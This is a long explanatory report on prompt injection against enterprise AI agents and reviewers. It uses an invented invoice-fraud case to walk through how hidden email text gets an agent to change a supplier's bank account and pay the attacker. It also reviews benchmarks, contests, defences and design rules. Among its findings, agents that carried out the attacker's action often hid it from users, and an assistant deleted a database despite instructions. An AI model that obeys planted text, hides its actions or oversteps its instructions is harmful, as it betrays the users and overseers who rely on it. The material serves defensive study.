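# Attacks on the decisions of enterprise AI systems, and attackers' use of AI to mount them

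## How enterprise AI systems decide, and how outside text changes the decision

Companies use AI systems to approve advertisements, screen job applicants, rank suppliers, sort email, review code and pay bills. Most of these systems use a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model processes whatever text it receives, so an outsider who can place words in an email, a web page or a file may be able to change what the system decides. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The term dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. David C adds that the security project OWASP ranks it first among the attacks that developers of language-model applications should consider.

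This section covers two kinds of AI system, agents and AI reviewers. An agent is built on a language model, and it chooses steps and carries them out through software tools, such as a mailbox, a search function or a payment system. An AI reviewer produces a judgement, such as approve or reject, safe or malicious, or hire or decline. One product can contain both.

### How an agent reaches a decision

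Marlow Pumps, an invented manufacturer, has an agent that handles invoices for its accounts department. The agent can read the department's mailbox, look up purchase orders, read and edit supplier records, and schedule bank transfers. One morning an invoice for £18,400 arrives from Harrow Castings, a long-standing supplier, for parts Marlow had ordered.

The controller, which is ordinary software around the model, first assembles a text. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) lists its usual contents as the user's requests, the earlier exchanges, the tool calls so far and their results. At Marlow the text starts with the developer's standing instructions (match each invoice to an order, pay the account on file), followed by the day's task and then Harrow's email. All of it is in the context window, the single body of text, including instructions and data,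 that a model processes before it produces its next output. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a likely next token, then another, until the output is complete.

The model's output is also text. It may be an answer for a person to read or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs in an agreed format. For example, a tool call might name the purchase-order search and give the order number from the invoice. The controller recognises the format, runs the search and adds the result to the context window. The model then processes the whole text again and produces its next output. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the controller ends the session. Payment software, rather than the model, acts on the bank account in response to a tool call, so there is room for checks that do not depend on the model.

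An attacker who gets text into the context window may want to change a judgement, a ranking or an action. If Marlow uses an AI reviewer to label each invoice genuine or suspect, the attacker wants the label "genuine", and the harm comes later, when somebody relies on that judgement. If Marlow asks the model which of five foundries to invite for the next contract, a sentence on a foundry's website could move that foundry up the ranking. This would be hard to notice because a ranking seldom has a correct version to compare it with. A transfer to the wrong bank account is an action, and the money has gone by the time anyone looks at it.

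Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) reports finding all three aims in text planted on live websites. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. Some of the payloads, or planted texts meant to change what a model does, urged an AI reviewer to approve a scam advertisement. Others promoted a phishing site in search results or tried to set off unauthorised transactions.

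### Why a model cannot reliably tell a command from a document

An older, related problem involves SQL, the language programs use to query databases. For years, attackers typed fragments of SQL into web forms, and careless programs passed them to the database, which executed them. Developers can fix this properly with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's entry separately so that the database engine never interprets the entry as a command. David C argues that prompt injection is a different fault, despite the resemblance. Engineers can enforce the division between commands and stored values in a database because the engine handles them differently, whereas a language model has only one operation, predicting the next token from all the text so far.

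Inside the model, instructions and retrieved material become one sequence of tokens, and the same layers of the network process all of it, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) sets out. Developers of current models tag each part of the text with a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person's request, and tool for material that comes back from outside. During training, they reward the model for giving system text priority over user text and for treating tool text as information only. But the tags are tokens too, and they make this behavior more likely without guaranteeing it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

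*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models of that time and found that they separated the two poorly and had no dedicated mechanism for doing so. Better prompts and extra training did not produce a model that separated them reliably and stayed useful. Developers have since trained newer models much more heavily to keep instructions and data apart.

More recently, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that four models internally represented text that sounded like a user's request as user text, even when it was tagged as tool output. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then applied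 it to real user messages wrapped in tool tags. It gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, and the tool role never more than 20 per cent.

Ye and colleagues studied models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. The largest commercial systems are probably much larger, so the exact figures may not carry over to them. An internal signal also does not by itself establish how a model will behave, but in this case the two were correlated. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the planted command registered least strongly as user text to 70 per cent where it registered most strongly.

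Marlow's agent is like a clerk who may sign payments and receives a note forged in the finance director's name. The forger has no access to the company's account and doesn't need any, because the clerk has it. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a component with high privileges makes a request on behalf of someone with few. Engineers can repair a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends designing on the assumption that the confusion will sometimes happen.

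OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses much the same comparison. An employer lets a customer-service worker grant refunds but caps them because some customers will lie. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, has called OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams and social engineering misleading. The clerk does have advantages that the model lacks. He can see that the director's note came out of a supplier's envelope, which would be enough to make most people stop. The tool tag similarly shows the model where text came from, but in the experiments of Ye and colleagues it had little effect compared with the style of the text.

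The comparison holds better when the forged note gives no order and simply states something false, such as that Harrow has changed banks, leaving the clerk to draw the usual conclusion. OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks it sees have moved in this direction, from crude commands towards plausible business correspondence, and that detecting such messages is the same task as detecting lies. Even a perfect separation of commands from data would not help Marlow much here, because the agent has to take some facts from the email to process the invoice.

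It is unclear whether the weakness is permanent. OpenAI has written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", as Fortune (2025) reported, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise describes it as a problem that can't be solved once and left behind. David C is more careful and says that there may never be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Researchers are working on models with separate regions for instructions and data, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* treats these as research directions, because it is difficult to make the labels that mark each region govern the model's behaviour.

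### Direct injection, indirect injection and ordinary break-ins

In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the manipulative instructions. For example, a Marlow employee might talk the invoice agent into approving his own inflated expense claim. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. The standard case is the hidden text in a supplier's email. The attacker never logs in to Marlow's systems, and the employee who asked the agent to process the email has done nothing wrong. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) gave an early systematic account of the indirect form, with working attacks on the researchers' own test applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

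Usage of "prompt injection" varies. Simon Willison, who coined the term and named it after SQL injection, reserves it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. He uses "jailbreaking" for a user tricking a model into saying what its maker forbids. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss the whole subject, because they see a chatbot that embarrasses its maker as the maker's problem. Indirect prompt injection is usually the more serious form for a company because it lets a stranger act with an employee's authority.

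Both forms differ from breaking in. A thief who steals the password or access key that Marlow's agent uses can log in to the payment system and send the money himself. A flaw in the program that opens PDF attachments might let an attacker run code on the server. Neither attack changes the model's decision, though the money may end up in the same place. The usual remedies are to change the password or key and to patch the program.

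News reports about "AI attacks" often group different kinds of attack together. In March 2026 attackers used a stolen publishing token to release two tampered versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. Users downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in three hours, according to *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (Help Net Security, 2026). The attackers compromised the software supply chain of AI products without deceiving any of the models that the package connects to.

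One incident can also involve more than one category. An attacker might steal a supplier's email password to deliver an injection, or use an injection to make an agent hand over its keys. In such cases, the step that achieved the attacker's goal matters most.

### Where outside text gets in

An AI-facing interface is any channel that carries outside text to a model. Companies often have more of these than they realise, because many carry text that no employee would think of as a message.

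Email is the simplest route for an attacker, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. Willison points out that an attacker can email a company's model and tell it what to do. An HTML email can also contain white text on a white background or text at zero size, which a person won't see but a program extracting the text will pass on with the rest. Calendar invitations work in a similar way and attract less suspicion. An outsider can send one with any text in the description field, and an agent may read it days later when someone asks about the week's appointments. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (Google, 2025) lists invitations, emails and documents as carriers of hidden instructions.

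Web pages differ because the attacker doesn't need to know who will read them, and one page can reach the agents of many companies. If Marlow's agent checks a supplier's website before approving a new account, everything on the page, including its code and reader comments, enters the agent's context window.

Files include invoices, contracts, spreadsheets and job applications. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, where a candidate adds hidden text asking for approval. The system then scores the CV according to instructions inside it. Outsiders may also file tickets, the entries in customer-support and software-development systems, which appear in an internal tool beside the work of colleagues. Willison describes an agent that could read publicly filed issues on the code-hosting site GitHub and also had access to private code.

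Tool descriptions are a less obvious source of outside text. An agent learns which tools it has from short texts that state what each tool does and when to use it, and these texts go into its context window. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, makes it easy to add tools from many suppliers. If Marlow installs a currency converter from an unknown developer, the developer's description of the tool enters the agent's context, and it can include instructions about payments. Gavish counts instructions in tools, as well as in data, as indirect prompt injection, and notes that an attack may need no input from the user.

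Memory means notes that an agent stores in one session and reads back in a later one. A false note about Harrow's bank details returns every time Harrow's name comes up, long after the email has been archived. The note appears as the agent's own record, without the sender's address. Messages from other agents raise the same problem. Marlow might use one agent to summarise incoming post and another to make payments. The second agent never sees the email, only a summary from an agent it has been set up to trust. If the first agent has accepted the false account number, the summary will contain it.

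### From hidden text to a wrong payment

Suppose an attacker has taken over the mailbox of a salesperson at Harrow Castings. The attacker waits for a real invoice and sends it on with a note added in invisible type. Posing as Marlow's own finance department, the attacker writes in the note that Harrow has changed banks, gives an account number, and asks for the supplier record to be updated before payment.

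When the email reaches the mailbox, Marlow could stop the attack with a classifier, a separate model that screens incoming text for instructions, as Google does for its Gemini assistant. It could also strip out everything a human reader would not see, which would remove this addition. A rule that admits mail only from known senders would not help, because Harrow is a known sender and the message does come from its server.

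The controller then copies the email into the context window. It can mark the email as outside material, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. A stricter design keeps free text away from the agent that makes payments. A separate program first extracts the invoice number, date and amount and passes on only those fields, so the note supposedly from the finance department does not reach the agent.

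In the original design, the model reads the note and then calls a tool that edits Harrow's record. Marlow's developers might have prevented this by reducing the agent's privileges when it read Harrow's mail. David C cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. Harrow isn't allowed to edit Marlow's supplier records, so an agent reading Harrow's mail shouldn't be allowed to either.

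Without that rule the record changes, and the attack becomes much harder to detect. In the next round of the loop, the agent looks up Harrow's account and receives the attacker's number from Marlow's own database. It then pays the account on file, as its instructions require, so someone who examined only this second decision would find no fault in it.

Payment software could still hold any transfer to a supplier whose bank account changed in the past thirty days until an employee has phoned the supplier on the number in the original contract. This check is deterministic, meaning the same facts always give the same result, however persuasive the email was. Gavish mentions a related control at Google, tool-chaining policies, which govern how an agent may combine its tools. Marlow could use such a policy to forbid a payment in the same session as a change of bank details.

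As a last check, many companies require a person to confirm large payments, but this safeguard depends on what the confirmation screen shows. If it shows only "Harrow Castings, £18,400" and the order number, the employee will approve the payment because every detail is correct. The screen also has to show that the account is new and where the change of account came from. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which gives design advice for agents, cautions that users may blindly confirm a warning, and employees who see forty such screens a day will tend to do so.

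After the transfer, only the records are left. David C advises companies to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call, partly because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones leave traces. Marlow may spot the attack in the log in time for the bank to recall the payment. The log is also the only way to establish what happened. Without it, the accounts department would see an altered record and a missing £18,400, and might as easily suspect one of its own staff as an outside attacker.

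### The lethal trifecta and what it leaves out

The best-known rule of thumb for judging such systems is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of June 2025. An agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker's text in the untrusted content can then make the agent collect private data and send it to the attacker. Even loading an image from a web address can send data out, because the address can contain the stolen information. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once, since nobody knows how to block the malicious text every time.

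The rule applies to Marlow's agent, which reads strangers' email, has the supplier list and can send replies, so an attacker could have it mail out the list. The rule does not cover the wrong payment, because the attacker in the example learns nothing secret and receives no message from the agent. Marlow could remove the third element of the trifecta by cutting off the agent's outgoing email and web access, and still lose the £18,400 through its own payment system.

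Willison acknowledged this gap in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), writing that the trifecta covers only data theft and that agents with tools face other, nastier risks. He was discussing Meta's Rule of Two, under which an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. The last property is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta because it includes changing state, which covers payments, deletions and edits to records. Willison welcomed the rule but noted that it allows an agent to combine untrustworthy input with the power to change things, as long as nothing sensitive is within reach. He thought this combination could do harm by itself.

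Andrew Bullen, head of AI security at the payments company Stripe, reached a similar position in a talk in March 2026. He proposed the name "lethal bifecta" for the combination of untrusted content and a sensitive action, according to *Lethal Bifecta*, an anonymous set of notes on the talk. The name is less widely used than Willison's. Bullen reasoned that an attacker who wants a harmful action only needs the agent to use the powers it already has, and doesn't have to get data out as a data thief does.

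An attacker can corrupt an approval even when the AI system has no tools and no secrets. Marlow's AI reviewer, for example, might only read an invoice and label it "genuine" or "suspect". Hidden text in the invoice can still change the label from "suspect" to "genuine", which does harm when the payment system or a tired employee acts on it. Meta states that its rule does not cover what it calls lower-consequence outcomes, such as misinformation in an agent's response. But an AI reviewer's response is its only output, and a wrong one may put a fraudulent advertisement in front of the public or a malicious program on the company's network.

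| What happens at Marlow | Untrusted text | Private data | Channel to the attacker | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mails the supplier list to an attacker | Required | Required | Required | Only to send |
| The agent pays the attacker's account | Required | Not required | Not required | Required |
| The AI reviewer passes a false invoice | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

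Untrusted text is the only entry that appears in all three rows. It is also the hardest to remove, because a reviewer has to read outside material to do its job.

### Three grades of evidence and two questions

Reports about these attacks use words such as "real-world" and "in the wild" for very different findings. A demonstration, also called a proof of concept, is a working attack shown by researchers. For example, a security firm might build a copy of Marlow's agent, send it the doctored invoice and watch the payment go to a test account. Researchers who repeat such trials report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system do what the attacker wanted. The rate depends heavily on whether the attack was adaptive, meaning that the attacker revised it in response to the defence.

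An observed attempt is a payload or attack found in the world, whether or not it worked. If Marlow's mail filter had caught the invoice, the invoice would have been an observed attempt. Such a finding suggests that somebody outside a laboratory tried the method, but that person may not be a threat actor, the usual term for a person or group that attacks systems with harmful or unlawful intent. For example, a website owner who plants text to keep AI crawlers away would hardly count as a threat actor.

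A confirmed effect requires evidence that a deployed system changed its decision or action because of the attack. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, and a detector of the first may reveal nothing about the second. Unit 42's scam advertisement was on a live page and contained hidden text clearly meant to influence an AI reviewer, yet Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a deployed ad checker. Because its analysts have little information about which payloads succeed, they grade severity by what the attacker intended.

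It is hard to show that a system made a decision because of outside text. A reviewer that approves an advertisement containing hidden text might have approved it without that text. Agents also make mistakes without an attacker. Help Net Security recounts how a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database in 2025 despite explicit instructions to change nothing. To confirm an effect at Marlow, investigators would want a log showing that the hidden text was in the context window just before the edit. Ideally, they would also run the same invoice through the system several times with the text and several times without it, because a model's output can vary between runs.

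Incidents also differ in whether the target was an AI system's decision and whether the attacker used AI, and either can be true without the other. A fraudster who types the hidden note to Marlow's agent by hand attacks an AI decision without using AI. One who has a chatbot write a convincing letter to a human bookkeeper uses AI to attack a person's decision. An attacker who has a model write a hundred versions of the hidden note and keeps the one that works uses AI to attack an AI decision. The LiteLLM compromise, like the letter to the bookkeeper, involved an attacker using AI but did not target an AI decision. Help Net Security attributes it to an autonomous bot that needed no human direction after its launch, and the bot exploited a compromised build process and a stolen token.

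## Controlled tests of how often agents can be steered

To learn how easily outside text can steer an agent, researchers usually build an imitation workplace and attack it. A test of Marlow's invoice agent would need a copy of the mailbox, some invented invoices and an empty bank account. The tester then knows exactly what the attacker planted and can see what the agent does without the planted text, which is seldom possible after a real incident.

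### How a test is built

The tester gives the agent a legitimate task, such as paying the week's invoices, and plants a payload where an outsider could have put it, such as the body of an email. Before the run, the tester defines what counts as success for the attacker, for example a transfer to a particular account. Afterward, a short program checks the imitation bank for that transfer.

The best-known test of this kind is *AgentDojo* (2024), which had 97 tasks and 629 security test cases at its release. Its agents work in four simulated settings: an office suite with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel-booking service and the messaging service Slack. The payloads sit inside realistic emails and files, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, and fixed checks inspect the simulated world afterwards, so no second language model has to judge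 whether the attack worked. AgentDojo also gave agents the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, because if an agent can't make a bank transfer for its own user, failing to make one for an attacker doesn't show that it resisted the attack.

Testers also have to measure lost usefulness. An agent that ignored all email would resist every attack by email, but it would also fail to pay invoices that arrived that way. *StepGuard* (2026), which puts a guard model in front of the agent's tools, therefore measures both the attack success rate and the share of legitimate tasks completed. It uses AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and include helpful instructions from third parties. An invoice that asks the payer to quote a reference number contains this kind of instruction. A defence that removed every outside instruction would do well on a test without such cases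 but would disrupt legitimate work at Marlow.

### Benchmarks, contests and system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to distinguish between them. Fixed benchmarks also keep using old attacks after developers have learned to resist them. Some researchers now pay people to invent new attacks.

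*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published contest devoted to indirect prompt injection. The AI security company Gray Swan ran it with British and American government institutes and several of the developers whose models were attacked. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models.

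In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the contestant controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. To win, the contestant must make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read, leave it out of the summary, and give no sign in its final message that anything happened. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored the message for concealment.

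The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 per cent of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called ordinary software tools (4.8 per cent) than against agents that operated a screen (3.1 per cent) or wrote code (2.5 per cent).

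These conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on what attackers can achieve in a single exchange. But every rough draft that a contestant tried counts as an attempt, which lowers the rates. All 13 models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them.

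The contest's findings about how attacks transfer between models may stay relevant for longer. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while attacks that had worked only on the weakest models rarely succeeded against the strongest. One template, with very small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker may therefore not need to know which model a company uses.

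An earlier contest produced much higher figures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, with average success rates of 27.1 per cent for indirect injection and 5.7 per cent for direct injection. The contest recorded about 62,000 successes, or 3.4 per cent of all attempts, so the averages must use a smaller denominator. The gap between direct and indirect injection is more informative than either figure, and it persists in newer models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low model failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

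Developers publish their own results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports results on a benchmark developed from Gray Swan's contests, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks selected because they worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases with one attempt and 2.0 per cent with 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded in 3.1 and 20.0 per cent of cases. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, but it tested Opus 5 without Anthropic's additional safeguards and GPT-5.6 Sol as the public receives it.

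The spread between models has since widened. In late 2026 Gray Swan published a tracker of its own test results. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and such models generally did worse. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7 per cent for another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

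*FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, comes closer to office work. It takes professional tasks from an existing benchmark and adds payloads modelled on attacks that PromptArmor's analysts had found. Attacks succeeded in 34.9 per cent of cases across the first 21 models. After PromptArmor added another model, the success rates for individual models ranged from 2.4 to 91.4 per cent. The table compares these results with those from Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic ran that benchmark on Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gray Swan ran it on the other three models. The two companies may have used different versions.

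| Model | Gray Swan's benchmark | FrontierBreach |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 50.0% |

Both tests separate the strong models from the weak, but their rates for Opus 5 differ by a factor of five. A company choosing between suppliers could use the ranking with some confidence, but it couldn't assume that its own agent would be steered at either rate.

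The kind of work an agent does matters as much as the model it uses. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45 per cent of attempts when it wrote code and 29.7 per cent when it used a web browser, both without added safeguards. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, succeeded in only 0.93 per cent of attempts in the browser. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found that the link between capability and resistance to attack was too weak to distinguish from chance.

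Developers are also hard to compare because they disclose different things. In a survey of their documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, found that Anthropic published results for four kinds of work and for repeated attempts, OpenAI published a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini models. Meanwhile, the public contests are growing. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 5.7 million attempts in the November round. Gray Swan runs these contests to collect jailbreaks as well as injections, so the November success rate of 2.8 per cent isn't comparable with the rates above.

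### Experiments on judgements

Researchers measure how much hidden text affects an AI reviewer by submitting the same document with and without it and comparing the scores, ranks or verdicts.

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which job applicants hide instructions in their CVs. Some types of attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Warning the model in its prompt reduced successful attacks by only 10.1 per cent and increased wrongful rejections of honest applicants by 12.5 per cent.

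*Are We There Yet?* (2024) tested models that review scientific papers. Hiding text in manuscripts raised the models' ratings and moved them further from those of human reviewers. In a simulated conference where authors had manipulated 5 per cent of the reviews, about 12 per cent of the papers lost their place in the top 30 per cent. Because places near the top are limited, a manipulated review can harm people who had nothing to do with it.

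*Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024) tests product rankings by asking a model for recommendations from an invented catalogue of coffee machines. Kumar and Lakkaraju added an optimised string of text to one machine's page at a time. A machine the model had seldom recommended and one it had usually ranked second both became much more likely to rank first. Marlow would face the same problem if a foundry put such a string on its website before Marlow asked a model for a shortlist.

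These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they may overstate the effects on current models. Newer contests have concentrated on agents, so there is less evidence on AI reviewers than on agents, and it is older. Dziemian and colleagues did include approval workflows, content-moderation screens and reviews of proposed code, but their main results group the scenarios by the agent's tools and don't separate judgements from other actions.

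### Why a low rate per attempt may not protect

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacker makes n attempts that don't affect one another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 - p, so all of them fail with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

1 - (1 - p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The attacker then has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. That chance reaches 50 per cent after 69 attempts. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent per attempt, as for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, 100 attempts give the attacker about an 18 per cent chance of getting through.

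An attacker doesn't have to aim every attempt at one company. If the payload is on a public web page, the number of attempts grows with the number of agents that read the page.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can be checked against published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for 1, 10 and 100 attempts with strong attacks, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen without added safeguards. The table compares these figures and the July 2026 results with what the formula predicts from the success rate of one attempt.

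| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The formula's predictions are too high in every row, and the error is largest where there were many attempts. This is because some scenarios are easy to break and others may be nearly impossible. An attacker who has failed 50 times in one scenario is probably facing a hard one, so further attempts are less likely to succeed than the average suggests.

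In Anthropic's screen-operation tests of Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54 per cent of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes came in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5 per cent of the time. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in about nine scenarios. The average would understate the risk to a company whose work resembled the vulnerable scenario, because an attacker there would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts.

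Attempts can also fail to be independent in a way that helps the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Companies can limit the number of attempts, n, by watching for failed ones and blocking the sender.

### Marking, training and screening

The simplest defence is to mark untrusted text, either with delimiters around it or with a change throughout, such as replacing every space with a special character. The marking continuously signals to the model which words came from outside. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., 2024) reports that such methods cut the attack success rate from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent with little effect on ordinary tasks. The tests used a fixed set of attacks that were not written to defeat the marking.

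The benefit of training models to rank instructions by source is harder to measure, because a new model differs from its predecessor in many other ways. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate of attacks fell from 31.5 to 3.7 per cent in the browser without added safeguards, and from 7.03 to 0.56 per cent in coding. However, Anthropic's automated attacker had practised the coding scenarios on earlier models, which may have made Opus 5 look better.

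Companies can also add screening. Anthropic uses probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the coding tests, probes reduced the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded against Opus 5 from 13 of 40 to 4. For Mythos 5, the number rose from 8 to 11, although the share of attempts that succeeded fell slightly. Differences of a few scenarios in a test this small may be due to chance.

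In its browser products, Anthropic combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent of scenarios. The test also covered only attacks that Anthropic's testers had written.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) is the main reason to be cautious about such results. It tested 12 published defences, including spotlighting, specially trained models and screening classifiers, with adaptive attacks designed for each one. In an adaptive attack, a program proposes a payload, observes how the defended system responds and revises the payload, often over many rounds. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates close to zero. The new attacks succeeded more than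 90 per cent of the time against most of them, as Willison noted in *New prompt injection papers*.

The researchers also ran a contest for human attackers, with ten models, five defences and tasks from AgentDojo. A payload counted only if the agent finished the user's task as well as the attacker's, a stricter condition than the automated attacks had to meet. The contestants still beat every defence. A determined attacker who can try many times and see the results can therefore probably get past any defence that relies on the model or a classifier recognising hostile text. Such defences make an attack take more effort, and they may be enough against somebody who plants a single crude payload.

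### Limiting what a successful injection can do

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a design that doesn't depend on recognising the payload. At Marlow, one model would receive only the accounts department's request and write a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account and pay. A second model, which has no tools, would read the email and fill in the amount. Ordinary software would run the program and track where each value came from, so it could refuse to pay any account number that came from an email.

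The planted note can't add a step that edits Harrow's record, because the program was complete before any model read the email. It could still make the second model extract a false amount, so Marlow would also need a rule that compares the amount with the purchase order. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. The difference comes mostly from tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds while doing them.

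*The Attacker Moves Second* did not test CaMeL, and better wording would not help an attacker add a step to CaMeL's program. But CaMeL's guarantee covers only what the company's rules cover, and it does little to protect an AI reviewer. A reviewer's verdict has to depend on the untrusted document, so no program written in advance can isolate the verdict from the document.

Meta's Rule of Two, which allows an unsupervised agent only two of three risky properties, is a design rule, so it has no attack success rate of its own. Its effect depends on what the company removes. Marlow's agent has all three, because it reads outside mail, has access to supplier records and makes payments. If Marlow takes away the payment tool, no email can make the agent pay anyone, even if the model scores badly on a benchmark. The agent is then less useful, because an employee has to make the payments.

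Human approval lets the agent keep the tool, but its protection depends on what the employee sees. In a related measurement, Dziemian and colleagues checked whether agents that had carried out the attacker's action concealed it in their final message. By their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so about 53 per cent of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 24 per cent of the time. An employee who relied on the agent's account would have missed many of these attacks. Marlow should therefore build its confirmation screen from the payment instruction itself and leave out the agent's description.

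### Two widely quoted figures

Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (June 2026) covers the AI Risk Quadrant, an assessment that scored each of 100 agents on how many ways an attacker could reach it, how much damage it could do and what controls it had. The assessment placed 11 per cent of the agents in a category named "Fortified Leaders", where many routes for attack are matched by strong defences. The article's headline presents this figure as the share of AI agents that survive a single hostile document.

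Tech Times describes no trial in which anyone gave the agents a hostile document. The 11 per cent is the share of products that fall in one category of a scoring scheme, so it can't be compared with an attack success rate. The category also can't serve as a list of safe agents, because it would exclude an agent with few routes for attack, however well that agent resisted. The scores may still help a buyer see which products combine wide access with weak controls.

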